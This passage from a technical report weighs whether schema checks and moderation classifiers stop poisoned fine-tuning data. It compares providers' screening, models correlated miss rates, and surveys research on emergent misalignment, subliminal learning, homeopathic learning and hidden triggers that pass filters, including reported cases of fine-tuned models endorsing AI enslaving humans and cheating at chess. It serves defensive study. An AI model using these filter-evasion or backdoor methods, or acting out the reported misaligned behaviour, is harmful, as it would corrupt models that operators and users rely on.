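Amazon's Bedrock service checks structure in some detail and also screens content. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* includes an error for jobs with materials that may conflict with the terms of Anthropic, whose models Bedrock can tune. An April 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also mentioned automated tests of model responses and warned that customers might have to pay for jobs that failed these tests. A later version for AWS's European cloud omits the warning, but that alone doesn't establish that the tests or the charges have stopped.

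Google's documentation puts less emphasis on harmful content. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists no moderation step between choosing a dataset and starting the job, though Google may run checks that the guide does not describe. Evaluation after training is optional, and the guide's example measures fluency. Google Cloud runs automated safety classifiers when customers use its models, and may log prompts if it suspects a violation. Those classifiers work after release, so they could limit the damage from a poisoned model but would not stop the poisoning.

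Thinking Machines Lab, whose Tinker service fine-tunes open-weight models, relies heavily on rules of use. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids many harmful uses and makes customers responsible for compliance, but it does not describe any screening of training data. A customer who poisons a model on purpose would already be ignoring the policy, and an honest customer could comply without noticing that their data is contaminated.

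The services also differ in how much they tell a customer whose data or model they reject.

| Service | Checks on the data | Checks on the tuned model | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Format, then policy violations | 13 categories | A general reason for a blocked file, the failed categories for a blocked model |
| Azure | Format, then four kinds of harm | The same four kinds | The kinds of harm, sometimes with a count |
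| Amazon Bedrock | Format, then conflicts with Anthropic's terms | Tests of responses, according to the April 2026 page | The line of a format error, but only a general notice about content |
| Google Cloud | Format and size | Optional evaluation | The number of dropped examples, with reasons for some |

### How much should a service explain?

Many complaints on OpenAI's forum come from developers who ran their data through the company's public moderation tool, removed anything it flagged, and still had the file rejected. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, one developer removed 17 flagged samples out of 900, without success. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer reported that the public tool flagged nothing even at a threshold of 0.001, and that OpenAI accepted the data for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 but rejected it for newer models. These individual reports are unverified, and developers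 whose files pass have little reason to post.

They are still plausible, because the two checks need not use the same classifier, policy or unit of text. The developer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* joined all the messages of each conversation before scoring them, while OpenAI's file check may judge them differently. OpenAI's message also refers to the behaviour that a file tries to teach, which may not be apparent in any one sample. The mismatch on Azure is easier to understand, because Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, had cleaned a dataset with OpenAI's tool and then submitted it to Microsoft's check.

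In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a developer ran two jobs at once with data that differed only in the role name, which was "system" in one and "developer" in the other. OpenAI blocked one job, and the other finished. The cause could be a classifier that reads role names, a random element in the check, or a bug.

More detail would help such users. Format errors are the easiest to explain in detail because the service already publishes the schema. AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?* shows that an error message can point to the line that broke the rule. Google Cloud returns the positions of some of the examples it dropped, with reasons such as too many tokens or an invalid image. An attacker learns little from either practice that isn't already in the documentation.

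The same detail about content failures could help an attacker learn what the classifier misses. A yes-or-no verdict on a file of 10,000 records reveals at most one bit, while a verdict on each record could reveal up to 10,000 bits, and scores would reveal more. In the thread that wguo6358 started, OpenAI's representative confirmed that the company had at first kept its error messages vague to prevent abuse. OpenAI planned to give more reasons, but would still not identify every skipped example.

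The same thread shows the problem with vague messages. wguo6358 believed that the service had wrongly flagged almost 80% of a set of industrial photographs. After several exchanges, some turned out to contain human faces, which the policy did not allow. A message that mentioned faces would have made those exchanges unnecessary and revealed little, because the rule was already public.

Vague messages also don't prevent trial and error. Several honest developers reported resorting to it, and a patient attacker could do the same. Limiting repeated submissions and watching for accounts that make many of them would probably protect better. A service could then tell every customer which category failed and how many samples it involved, but show the exact records only to customers it has vetted. Anyone who disputes the result should be able to reach a person. The political-discourse researcher asked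 OpenAI for an exception and had received no reply almost three weeks later.

### What official guidance and law require

Official texts give operators goals and lists of measures more than a complete procedure. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists cleaning the training data as a mitigation for poisoning, but it is voluntary and does not set an acceptable miss rate. *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025), from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, includes data and model poisoning among its ten main risks. It recommends tracking where data came from, vetting suppliers, versioning datasets and testing models for signs of poisoning.

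In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, including those of the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, put more weight on data integrity. They advise recording the origin of data, verifying it with cryptographic hashes and authenticating changes with digital signatures. Steps 1, 6 and 7 of the procedure follow the same reasoning. A signature can establish who approved a record, but not whether the record is true or safe.

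Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have, where appropriate, security measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data. The article also covers poisoned pre-trained components, which matters to a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. It does not prescribe schema validation, moderation or any particular threshold, so the provider has to justify its own choice of measures.

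## Whether two checks protect better than one

A provider might argue for using both checks because a harmful sample must then get past two instead of one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual calculation, in which an attack's chance of getting through is the product of the layers' miss rates if the layers fail independently. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of harmful samples would together miss 1%.

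For a schema check and a moderation classifier, the argument needs four premises:

1. Each check catches some harmful samples.
2. The two checks miss different samples.
3. Attackers cannot choose samples that both checks miss.
4. The few samples that remain do little damage.

### How two error rates combine

Let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates of two checks on the same harmful samples, and r the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, a miss by one check makes a miss by the other no more or less likely. If r is positive, the two tend to miss the same samples. The share that both miss is

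$$m_{\text{both}}=m_1m_2+r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this formula to safeguards around a chatbot. If each check misses 10% of harmful samples, the joint miss rate is 1% when r is 0 and 5.5% when r is 0.5. When r is 1, it is 10% and the second check adds nothing. At r = 0.5, the second check still stops almost half of what the first misses, but the pair lets through more than five times as many harmful samples as multiplying the two miss rates would predict.

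A second check also adds false positives. If the checks flag harmless samples independently, at rates f₁ and f₂, the share that at least one of them flags is

$$f_{\text{either}}=1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)$$

If two checks each wrongly flag 2% of harmless samples, and their errors are independent, rejecting every sample that either check flags gives a false alarm rate of 3.96%. That is 396 false alarms among 10,000 harmless samples, compared with 200 for one check. The combined rate is lower when the errors are positively correlated, because the chects more often flag the same harmless samples. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 2.98%.

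An operator who instead removes only the samples that both checks flag accepts more misses in exchange for fewer false positives. If the errors are independent, the false positive rate falls to 0.04%, but two 10% miss rates become 19%, because a sample gets through if either check misses it. A second check therefore reduces misses only if it can reject samples that the first has passed.

### What each check catches on its own

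Classifiers catch some harmful samples. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran five moderation tools on 1,500 harmful questions with answers. The tools caught 74% (GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model), 72% (WildGuard), 57% (Llama Guard 2), 51% (Google's ShieldGemma) and 40% (OpenAI's moderation service).

There seems to be no comparable figure for schema checks, and any figure would depend heavily on who made the samples. Someone who pastes in conversations from another source may leave wrong roles or extra fields. If a schema stops 30% of such careless poison, a classifier stops 90%, and their errors are independent, adding the schema to the classifier reduces the share that gets through from 10% to 7%.

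Even that gain could disappear if structural faults occur only in crude samples that the classifier would catch anyway. Every sample the classifier misses would then have a valid structure, and 10% would still pass. The correlation between the two checks' misses would be only about 0.22, the highest value that miss rates of 70% and 10% allow. A correlation that looks low can therefore mean that one check stops nothing the other would miss.

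### Whether they miss different samples

A schema check and a moderation classifier may miss some of the same poisoned examples, even though the first ignores meaning and the second mostly ignores structure. Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate people would fail on different inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which such programs, all written to one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, apparently because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini review this research in *Modelling software design diversity*. They call the assumption of independent failures untenable but still expect several versions to be more reliable than one.

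*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether two AI safeguards protect better than one. It tested checks on AI agents' actions, such as a command to delete a database. One check was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. On the 560 actions that deserved blocking, the rules missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same 1.4% of actions, and the observed figure was 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43.

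Rules and a model therefore made a much better pair than two models. Yang also formed every trio from four judges, then added either the rules or the remaining judge. Across the four trios, the rules caught 86 actions that all three judges had let through, and the remaining judge caught 22. These totals count some actions more than once and treat a request for human review as a miss. Making one check more accurate did not always improve the combination. An extra set of rules cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that any trio had let through.

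These results are somewhat encouraging, but Yang's rules checked for dangerous content, while a schema checks only form. Nobody was trying to evade the checks, and there were too few data to establish that the errors were independent. The rules also missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a mostly cloud-computing collection that they were not designed to cover. With a miss rate that high, even a fully independent check would stop only about half of what the other check misses.

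The correlated errors found in pairs of judges suggest that adding a second moderation model may protect less than expected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also reports correlated errors between language models and a different kind of judging model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, so the problem may grow.

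A test of the tuned model can have the same blind spots as the filter on its data. *DETER* (2026), which studies how to keep medical knowledge out of a model, acknowledges this risk because the same classifier selected the training data and defined some of the test sets. Azure's checks on data and on tuned models cover the same four kinds of harm, so wrong drug doses could pass both.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about AI safety methods in general. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when their failures coincide perfectly. They compared seven methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail. The three methods that fit most easily into current training, including learning from human feedback, shared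 almost all their weaknesses. Four of the seven methods seemed vulnerable to emergent misalignment, which fine-tuning data can cause. Because the analysis is theoretical and exploratory, it identifies failures that methods might share but does not measure how often they share them.

Average miss rates can also make two checks look independent when they are not. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, studied programs that detect intruders in computer networks and recommended measuring each program separately for each type of attack. The travel company's file of 10,000 records, which included 80 harmful records of three types, illustrates why. The table assumes that the classifier would have missed half of the `administrator` records if it had received them.

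| Type of harmful record | Records | Schema misses | Classifier misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction from an `administrator` | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Request for card details | 40 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Trigger with a harmless-looking answer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 60 | 34 | 24 |

The schema stops all ten `administrator` records that the classifier would miss, but neither check stops any of the trigger records. If the attacker sent only trigger records, all of them would pass. The checks look almost independent overall because the average combines these two opposite patterns. The schema misses 75% of the harmful records and the classifier misses 42.5%, so 31.9% would pass both checks if the checks were independent, close to the actual rate of 30%.

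### When the attacker chooses the samples

Miss rates are measured on a particular set of samples, and an attacker can send different ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent layers of defence, but considers them unlikely to be sufficient because these layers focus on preventing accidents. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities make sense even for deliberate attacks, because they can describe the defender's uncertainty about what the attacker will do next. However, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that attackers control the mix of attacks, which makes past averages a poor guide.

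How well a safeguard works can depend on which attack the attacker chooses. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around an older chatbot against attacks designed with knowledge of the defences. A moderation classifier reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 74% without safeguards to 3%. A different type succeeded against the same classifier 19% of the time, with a thirtieth of the search effort.

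In every comparison precise enough to tell, more attacks got through the combined safeguards than multiplying the separate results had predicted. Multiplication also underestimated how often the combination would refuse harmless requests, predicting 60% when the actual rate was 83%. These were attacks on a chatbot's prompts, so the percentages don't carry over to training data.

A contractor trying to poison the data may not know which classifier the company uses, may have only one chance to submit data, and must write samples that teach the model the behaviour they want. Getting past one safeguard can also make it harder to get past another, so far fewer inputs may pass all the safeguards than testing each one separately would suggest.

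An ordinary chat schema creates little conflict of this kind, because a record can contain almost any answer and still meet the schema's rules. If the attacker writes only valid records, the schema stops none of them, and the share that passes both checks rises from 7% to 10%, the same as with the classifier alone. The schema then helps only by ensuring that the classifier receives all the text the model will learn from.

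That benefit can be larger than the one it replaces. Suppose there is no schema, and a quarter of the harmful samples have their harmful text in a field that the training program uses but the classifier never receives. The classifier misses all of those samples and 10% of the rest:

$$0.25\times 100\%+0.75\times 10\%=32.5\%$$

A closed schema brings the figure back to 10%, either by rejecting the extra field or by requiring the operator to declare the field and pass its text to the classifier. Multiplying the two checks' miss rates doesn't capture this gain, because the schema lowers the classifier's miss rate.

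Two checks are redundant if they do the same job, so that one can compensate when the other fails. Two moderation classifiers are redundant, though correlated errors make each a weaker backup. A schema check and a classifier are mostly complementary because each does a job the other can't, so they offer less protection when one fails. If the classifier fails, the schema check will accept poisoned examples that are correctly formatted. If the schema check fails, the classifier may miss more as well.

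To back up the classifier, an operator needs another check that can judge meaning or detect patterns, such as expert review or a comparison across samples. Littlewood and Strigini recommend "tailored diversity", which means choosing each layer for its strength against whatever is most likely to get through the others.

None of this matters much when harmful records come from faulty exports or careless collection, because nobody is adapting to the checks. Error rates measured on similar data are then a reasonable guide to how the checks will perform.

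### What the missed samples do in training

Cheruvu and colleagues also tested whether filtering alone is enough to protect a model. They mixed toxic conversations into friendly small talk and used the mix to fine-tune three chatbots: BART (140 million parameters), BlenderBot (400 million) and Llama-2-Chat (7 billion). In one dataset, 12,000 of 40,000 samples had offensive replies. In the other, 2,200 of 22,000 had replies that were bad in context, such as agreement with a toxic message.

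Cheruvu and colleagues then removed every sample that a classifier flagged and trained the chatbots on the rest. They compared three classifiers: an OpenAI moderation model, Google's Perspective service and Llama-2-Chat itself, which they asked whether it would be safe to continue the conversation. The table gives the percentage of toxic replies to 1,000 toxic messages, averaged over three training runs.

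| Chatbot and type of poison | No poison | Unfiltered | Llama-2 filter | OpenAI filter | Perspective filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, offensive | 4.6 | 14.2 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| BART, offensive | 2.5 | 22.8 | 12.6 | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| Llama-2, offensive | 8.8 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 38.0 | 29.0 |
| BlenderBot, bad in context | 13.1 | 69.9 | 42.6 | 60.2 | 52.5 |
| BART, bad in context | 10.0 | 79.8 | 52.1 | 75.3 | 67.7 |
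| Llama-2, bad in context | 13.1 | 59.6 | 44.1 | 53.0 | 51.7 |

No filter brought any chatbot's toxicity back down to what it was without poison. Filtering removed between 6% and 80% of the added toxicity. The Llama-2 filter was a fairly accurate classifier, with F1 scores of 0.91 on offensive samples and 0.89 on the others, but the Llama-2 chatbot trained on its filtered data still gave more than three times as many toxic replies as the one trained on clean data.

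The test was severe because so much of the data was toxic. Even a filter that missed only 10% of the offensive samples would have left 1,200 of them, and the argument for layering depends on only a "few" getting through. But the classifier that graded the replies detected only about 60% of toxic ones, so the true rates of toxic replies were probably higher. Adding safe replies to the training data worked much better than filtering alone.

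Yang, Tao and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poison. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on each of five ordinary tasks, such as writing database queries or summarising chats. Some runs included all 1,500 of their harmful question-and-answer pairs, and others included only the 392 that GPT-4o had missed. They asked each fine-tuned model 700 harmful questions. The next table gives the percentage of questions that received a harmful answer, averaged over the five tasks.

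| Model | No harmful pairs | All 1,500 pairs | The 392 missed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 4.1 | 62.7 | 36.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.2 | 55.5 | 11.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.3 | 58.1 | 18.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.2 | 55.0 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 3.7 | 52.6 | 39.1 |

The filter removed 74% of the harmful pairs but, on average, prevented only about half of the damage. In one run with Gemma, the pairs it missed made up 0.5% of a large database-query dataset, yet the rate of harmful answers rose from 4.5% to 46.6%. A schema check would probably not have helped, because the pairs were formatted as ordinary questions and answers.

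The missed pairs seem to have been milder than typical ones. On average, 500 randomly chosen pairs led to harmful answers 50% of the time, compared with 31% for the 392 missed pairs and 24% for 100 random pairs. Classifiers probably catch the most explicit samples most easily, which gives some support to the premise that the samples they miss do less damage. But Yang, Tao and colleagues still found that the missed pairs had a large effect.

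Filtering can also leave safety risks in data that nobody has poisoned. *DataShield* (2026) tested methods for predicting which harmless samples will weaken a model's safety. It reports that one model fine-tuned on a general instruction dataset, with the riskiest 20% removed, still failed 60% of the time on a test with harmful requests, compared with 12.75% before fine-tuning.

The damage from missed samples depends largely on how many the attacker submitted. If 10% of poisoned samples get past both checks, an attacker who plants 50 gets about five through, which may be too few for a backdoor. To get 50 through, the attacker has to plant about 500, and the checks will flag around 450 of them. If only 1% get past both checks, the attacker has to plant about 5,000. A lower miss rate therefore makes an attack larger and easier to notice, if the operator investigates the flagged samples and limits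 how many each contributor can submit. This protection disappears if the attacker finds a kind of sample that both checks nearly always miss.

### Why filtering works better for some pretraining data

Filtering has had more success in keeping specific knowledge out of a model during pretraining. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents related to dangerous biology. A program searched each document for terms from a list. In one version, a classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data.

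The filtered models scored no better than chance on one test of the unwanted knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

This result doesn't support multiplying the two stages' miss rates because, as in *PGuard*, the second stage reviewed only what the first had flagged. It could therefore reduce false positives but not misses. Both filtered versions used the list alone for the first 500 billion tokens, and only one used the classifier for the last 50 billion.

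Better evidence for layering comes from combining the filter with circuit breaking, a later training step that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material. Filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which circuit breaking prevented. Further training quickly undid circuit breaking used alone, but not filtering. The two methods covered different weaknesses, although the combination failed when testers both supplied the information and retrained the model.

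Even in pretraining, a filter's misses matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately added errors to a filter's labels. When the filter was otherwise accurate, even a small increase in errors made it much less effective. In larger models, flagging more text compensated for some errors but sacrificed useful knowledge. The paper also suggests, without testing it, that much larger models could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that get through. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that even removing every sample of a harmful dataset does not determine how quickly the model could learn the material later.

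O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for scientific knowledge because precise facts come from a small part of the training data. A tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests doesn't require precise facts, and they found that models pretrained on data filtered for toxicity were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful behaviour. Poisoned fine-tuning data usually targets such tendencies. The model already has most of the knowledge it needs, so the samples that get past the checks only have to change the situations in which it uses that knowledge.

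## Samples that pass both checks and still change the model

The harmful pairs that GPT-4o missed in the filtering test by Yang, Tao and colleagues still contained harmful answers, so a better classifier could have caught them. Other datasets would pass even a perfect classifier, because each sample is acceptable on its own and the harm comes from what a model learns from many of them together.

Weak evidence adds up across samples. Suppose every answer in a file is independently 2% more likely to come from a biased writer than from an unbiased one. A reader can learn almost nothing from one answer, but 1,000 of them together are 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 400 million, times more likely to come from the biased writer. Training also combines many small influences, because every sample moves the same weights. A sample-level check judges each record separately, so it never accumulates that evidence.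 A lecture at MIT (2026) made a similar point about people and language models that inspect a dataset a few examples at a time.

Datasets deliberately built from harmless-looking samples got past the detection systems of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025). Similar effects can arise without an attacker.

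### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which each answer contained a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, including some in which the model wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. They trained the model through OpenAI's service, so the training file must have passed whatever checks OpenAI applied at the time.

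In a control experiment, the flawed code stayed the same, but users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The resulting model did not become broadly misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes one possible explanation, that training strengthens a harmful persona the model already has. Someone who secretly plants flaws in a customer's code is probably malicious, but writing the same code for a teacher is just helpful.

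A filter that judges only the answers would give the control dataset the same scores as the other dataset, although only the other one made the model misaligned. A filter that also reads the requests could distinguish them, but only if its policy covers hidden security flaws, which ordinary harm categories such as hate and violence do not.

Low rates of misalignment are weak evidence that flawed data caused it. *Position* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on two benign datasets, one of which expressed a taste for toilet humour, made 4.5% and 5.9% of coherent answers misaligned. An earlier experiment with deliberately flawed code produced about 4%. Qi and colleagues found earlier that benign data can weaken refusals, so some of what researchers call emergent misalignment may be general damage from fine-tuning. That explanation fits higher rates less well. When Paulo and colleagues trained the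 open-weight model OLMo 3 7B on wrong career advice, about 45% of its answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned, and they note that benign versions of such datasets don't have a comparable effect.

### How much of the data has to be flawed

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a test that varied the share of incorrect answers in 6,000 samples. Misalignment appeared only after that share reached a level somewhere between 25% and 75%. An internal feature linked to the harmful persona was already active at 5%, when tests of the model's answers still showed no misalignment.

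Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5% of their bad-advice samples, about 295, with no other data produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set of 5,900. This only seems to contradict the mixture results, because the mixtures also contained thousands of correct answers that counteracted the flawed ones. The effect of a given share of flawed data therefore depends on the rest of the data. About 59 samples, or 1%, were too few to cause substantial misalignment unless the training repeated them many times.

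The samples also differed in influence. Removing a random fifth of the career advice hardly changed the misalignment rate. Removing the fifth that influence functions rated most influential lowered the rate from 45% to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. A filter that removes only some of the bad samples could therefore increase misalignment if it removes the least influential ones.

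Moderation would probably stop the bad-advice data. WildGuard classed all of those samples as unsafe, and in a half-and-half mixture of good and bad advice, it almost always ranked the bad advice as more unsafe. Flawed code is a better example of data that passes both checks, though a security scanner could catch many of the flaws.

Adding good data can hide the problems caused by samples that pass both checks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines this dilution and two other common remedies. Each can produce a model that behaves well in standard tests but badly in contexts that resemble the flawed training data.

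In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,500 samples of risky financial advice, and between 19% and 25% of its answers became misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions to the training data brought the rate down to between 3% and 6%, about the same as the original model's 4.8%. The researchers then repeated the training on this mixture with a special system message added to the risky samples only. The new models looked just as safe without that message, but 49% to 54% of their answers were misaligned when it was present.

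### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, the samples contain no visible flaw. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tune a "student" on them. The student starts as a copy of the same base model and never receives the instruction about owls, but when asked for its favourite animal, it may name the owl far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

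The filter in these experiments is a strict structural check. Clarke and colleagues, who used the same kind of data, accepted only lists of 5 to 10 whole numbers between 1 and 999. They allowed no characters except digits, brackets, commas and spaces, and banned 13 numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 666 and 911. The remaining lists would pass a moderation classifier.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the original experiment with 10,000 lists for each trait. They compared each student with a control student trained on lists that the same model produced without the special instruction. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. In the most extreme case, the Qwen student of a teacher instructed to love Donald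 Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. But training on lists from teachers instructed to love elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen name those animals less often.

The researchers also tested whether the trait could be detected from the lists alone. A simple classifier, trained to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, ranked a panda list above an ordinary list only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A better classifier might do better, but this one was trained on lists already labelled with the trait, which a company screening a file would not have.

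Narrowing the format further doesn't reliably help. Ten numbers between 1 and 999 can carry up to about 100 bits, while choosing one animal out of a thousand takes only ten. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected single-digit lists, which carry at most 33 bits, to weaken the effect, but it became stronger for nearly every animal they tested. They suggest that the signal may be more concentrated when the teacher has fewer numbers to choose from.

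### How numbers can carry a preference

An instruction to love owls changes a model's internal activity, which slightly changes the probability of each number it could write next. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* traces the effect to a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to that activity. Adding a suitable vector has much the same effect as the instruction. As the student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, it acquires a similar vector, which also changes its answers about animals.

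This helps explain why the effect is strongest when the teacher and student share a base model. The same change in internal activity is less likely to affect numbers and animals together in a model with different weights. A laboratory that trains on text from another company's model therefore has some protection, although a few researchers have found weak transfer between base models.

Students may not learn exactly what the teacher's instruction specified. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher instructed to love or hate cats. Students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of their answers, and students of the cat-hating teacher did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The students had apparently learned to mention cats but picked up little of the teacher's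 opinion of them. For the colour crimson, however, the difference between love and hatred did carry over to the students' answers.

Traits more serious than a fondness for cats have also passed in this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. In another test, a teacher cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

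An ordinary fine-tuning file could not have produced either of those figures, because the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. Those probabilities contain far more information than the tokens the teacher wrote. In a third test, students learned from text alone. The teacher was good at counting letters and answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, from which Dubiński and colleagues removed anything about letters or spelling. Training on its answers raised the students' accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. The French backdoor also passed to students through text alone, but that version used 4.5 million number lists.

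Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, study two related effects in more natural data. In phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday questions, and a language model told what the trait is filters out answers with even subtle signs of it. The trait still reaches the student, though later work found faint traces in the remaining answers that people and models could often identify. In the other effect, a preference passes to the student through the choice of which samples to keep from an existing dataset, so every record can be authentic.

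### The dispute over LoRA

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that the effect was fragile. The rank of a LoRA add-on limits the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. For cats, Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at rank 8 and weaker at lower and higher ranks. It disappeared when they trained all the weights.

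The effect also depended on the system message, which acted like an unplanned trigger. Their students trained with Qwen's standard system message, which gives the model's name and maker. At rank 8, students tested with the same message named a cat in 39.0% of their answers. The rate was 2.6% with an empty message and 1.0% with one that called the model ChatGPT. Most of the effect vanished when Nief and colleagues switched off the LoRA add-on only at the word "Qwen".

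In November, Feng and colleagues challenged the LoRA part of the argument. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher rate. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer of the trait no longer peaked at the middle ranks and was strongest at the lowest. With 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student only 3%, but with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the trait strongly.

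Longer training alone does not explain why more data strengthened the trait. Students of higher rank that trained on 10,000 lists 40 times showed less of it than those that trained on 25,800 lists twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small set of lists but has to imitate the teacher more generally to fit a large one. Penalties that keep the student close to its original weights also strengthened the effect, although developers might expect them to limit side effects. The timing of a penalty may matter, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports less transfer with one that is strongest early in training.

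Clarke and colleagues also found evidence against the claim that LoRA causes the effect. In all nine of their runs with full fine-tuning, they passed a trait to Gemma 3 4B, although the model later lost it in six. Van der Weijden and colleagues used only rank-8 LoRA, so their replication confirms the effect but cannot show whether LoRA causes it.

The evidence favours Feng and colleagues on full fine-tuning, which seems to need more data but does not prevent the transfer. The dependence on context that Nief and colleagues found still stands, so an operator who tests a model under a different system message from the one in the training data could miss a trait that customers will encounter.

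### Homeopathic learning

In homeopathic learning, the poisoned samples can be almost inert until someone adds clean ones, whereas the data in subliminal learning has an effect by itself. Clarke and colleagues named homeopathic learning after homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose followers believe that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then gave it requests from a user called Michael to continue lists of numbers. The poisoned samples were 5,000 of the resulting lists, none of which contained any German. The clean samples came from the same model without the German instruction, in response to requests that used other names or none. Clarke and colleagues then trained student models on various mixtures and gave them ten everyday prompts, such as a request for a short story. The table gives the share of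 German answers at the end of training when the prompt mentioned Michael. Each figure is an average over three runs unless it is given as an upper limit.

| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | German answers for Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 72% |
| 5,000, with as many training steps as the mixture above | 0 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | At most 4% |
| 1,500 | 100,000 | 70% |
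| 500 | 100,000 | 18% |
| 400 | 100,000 | 0% |

In the mixture with 72%, students answered in English whenever the question mentioned another name or no name. The third row rules out longer training, and the fourth rules out a shortage of poisoned samples. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the samples in nine versions of the experiment, the German answers disappeared in all nine. The student therefore needs a feature that only the poisoned samples have.

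The poison's effect rises and then falls as its proportion in the training set increases. With a training set of 30,000 lists, students gave no German answers when all the lists were clean or all were poisoned. The average rate of German answers peaked at 58.7%, when 30% of the lists were poisoned. A second set of runs reached only 36.7% at that proportion, so the height of the peak is uncertain. Gemma 3 4B showed the same rise and fall.

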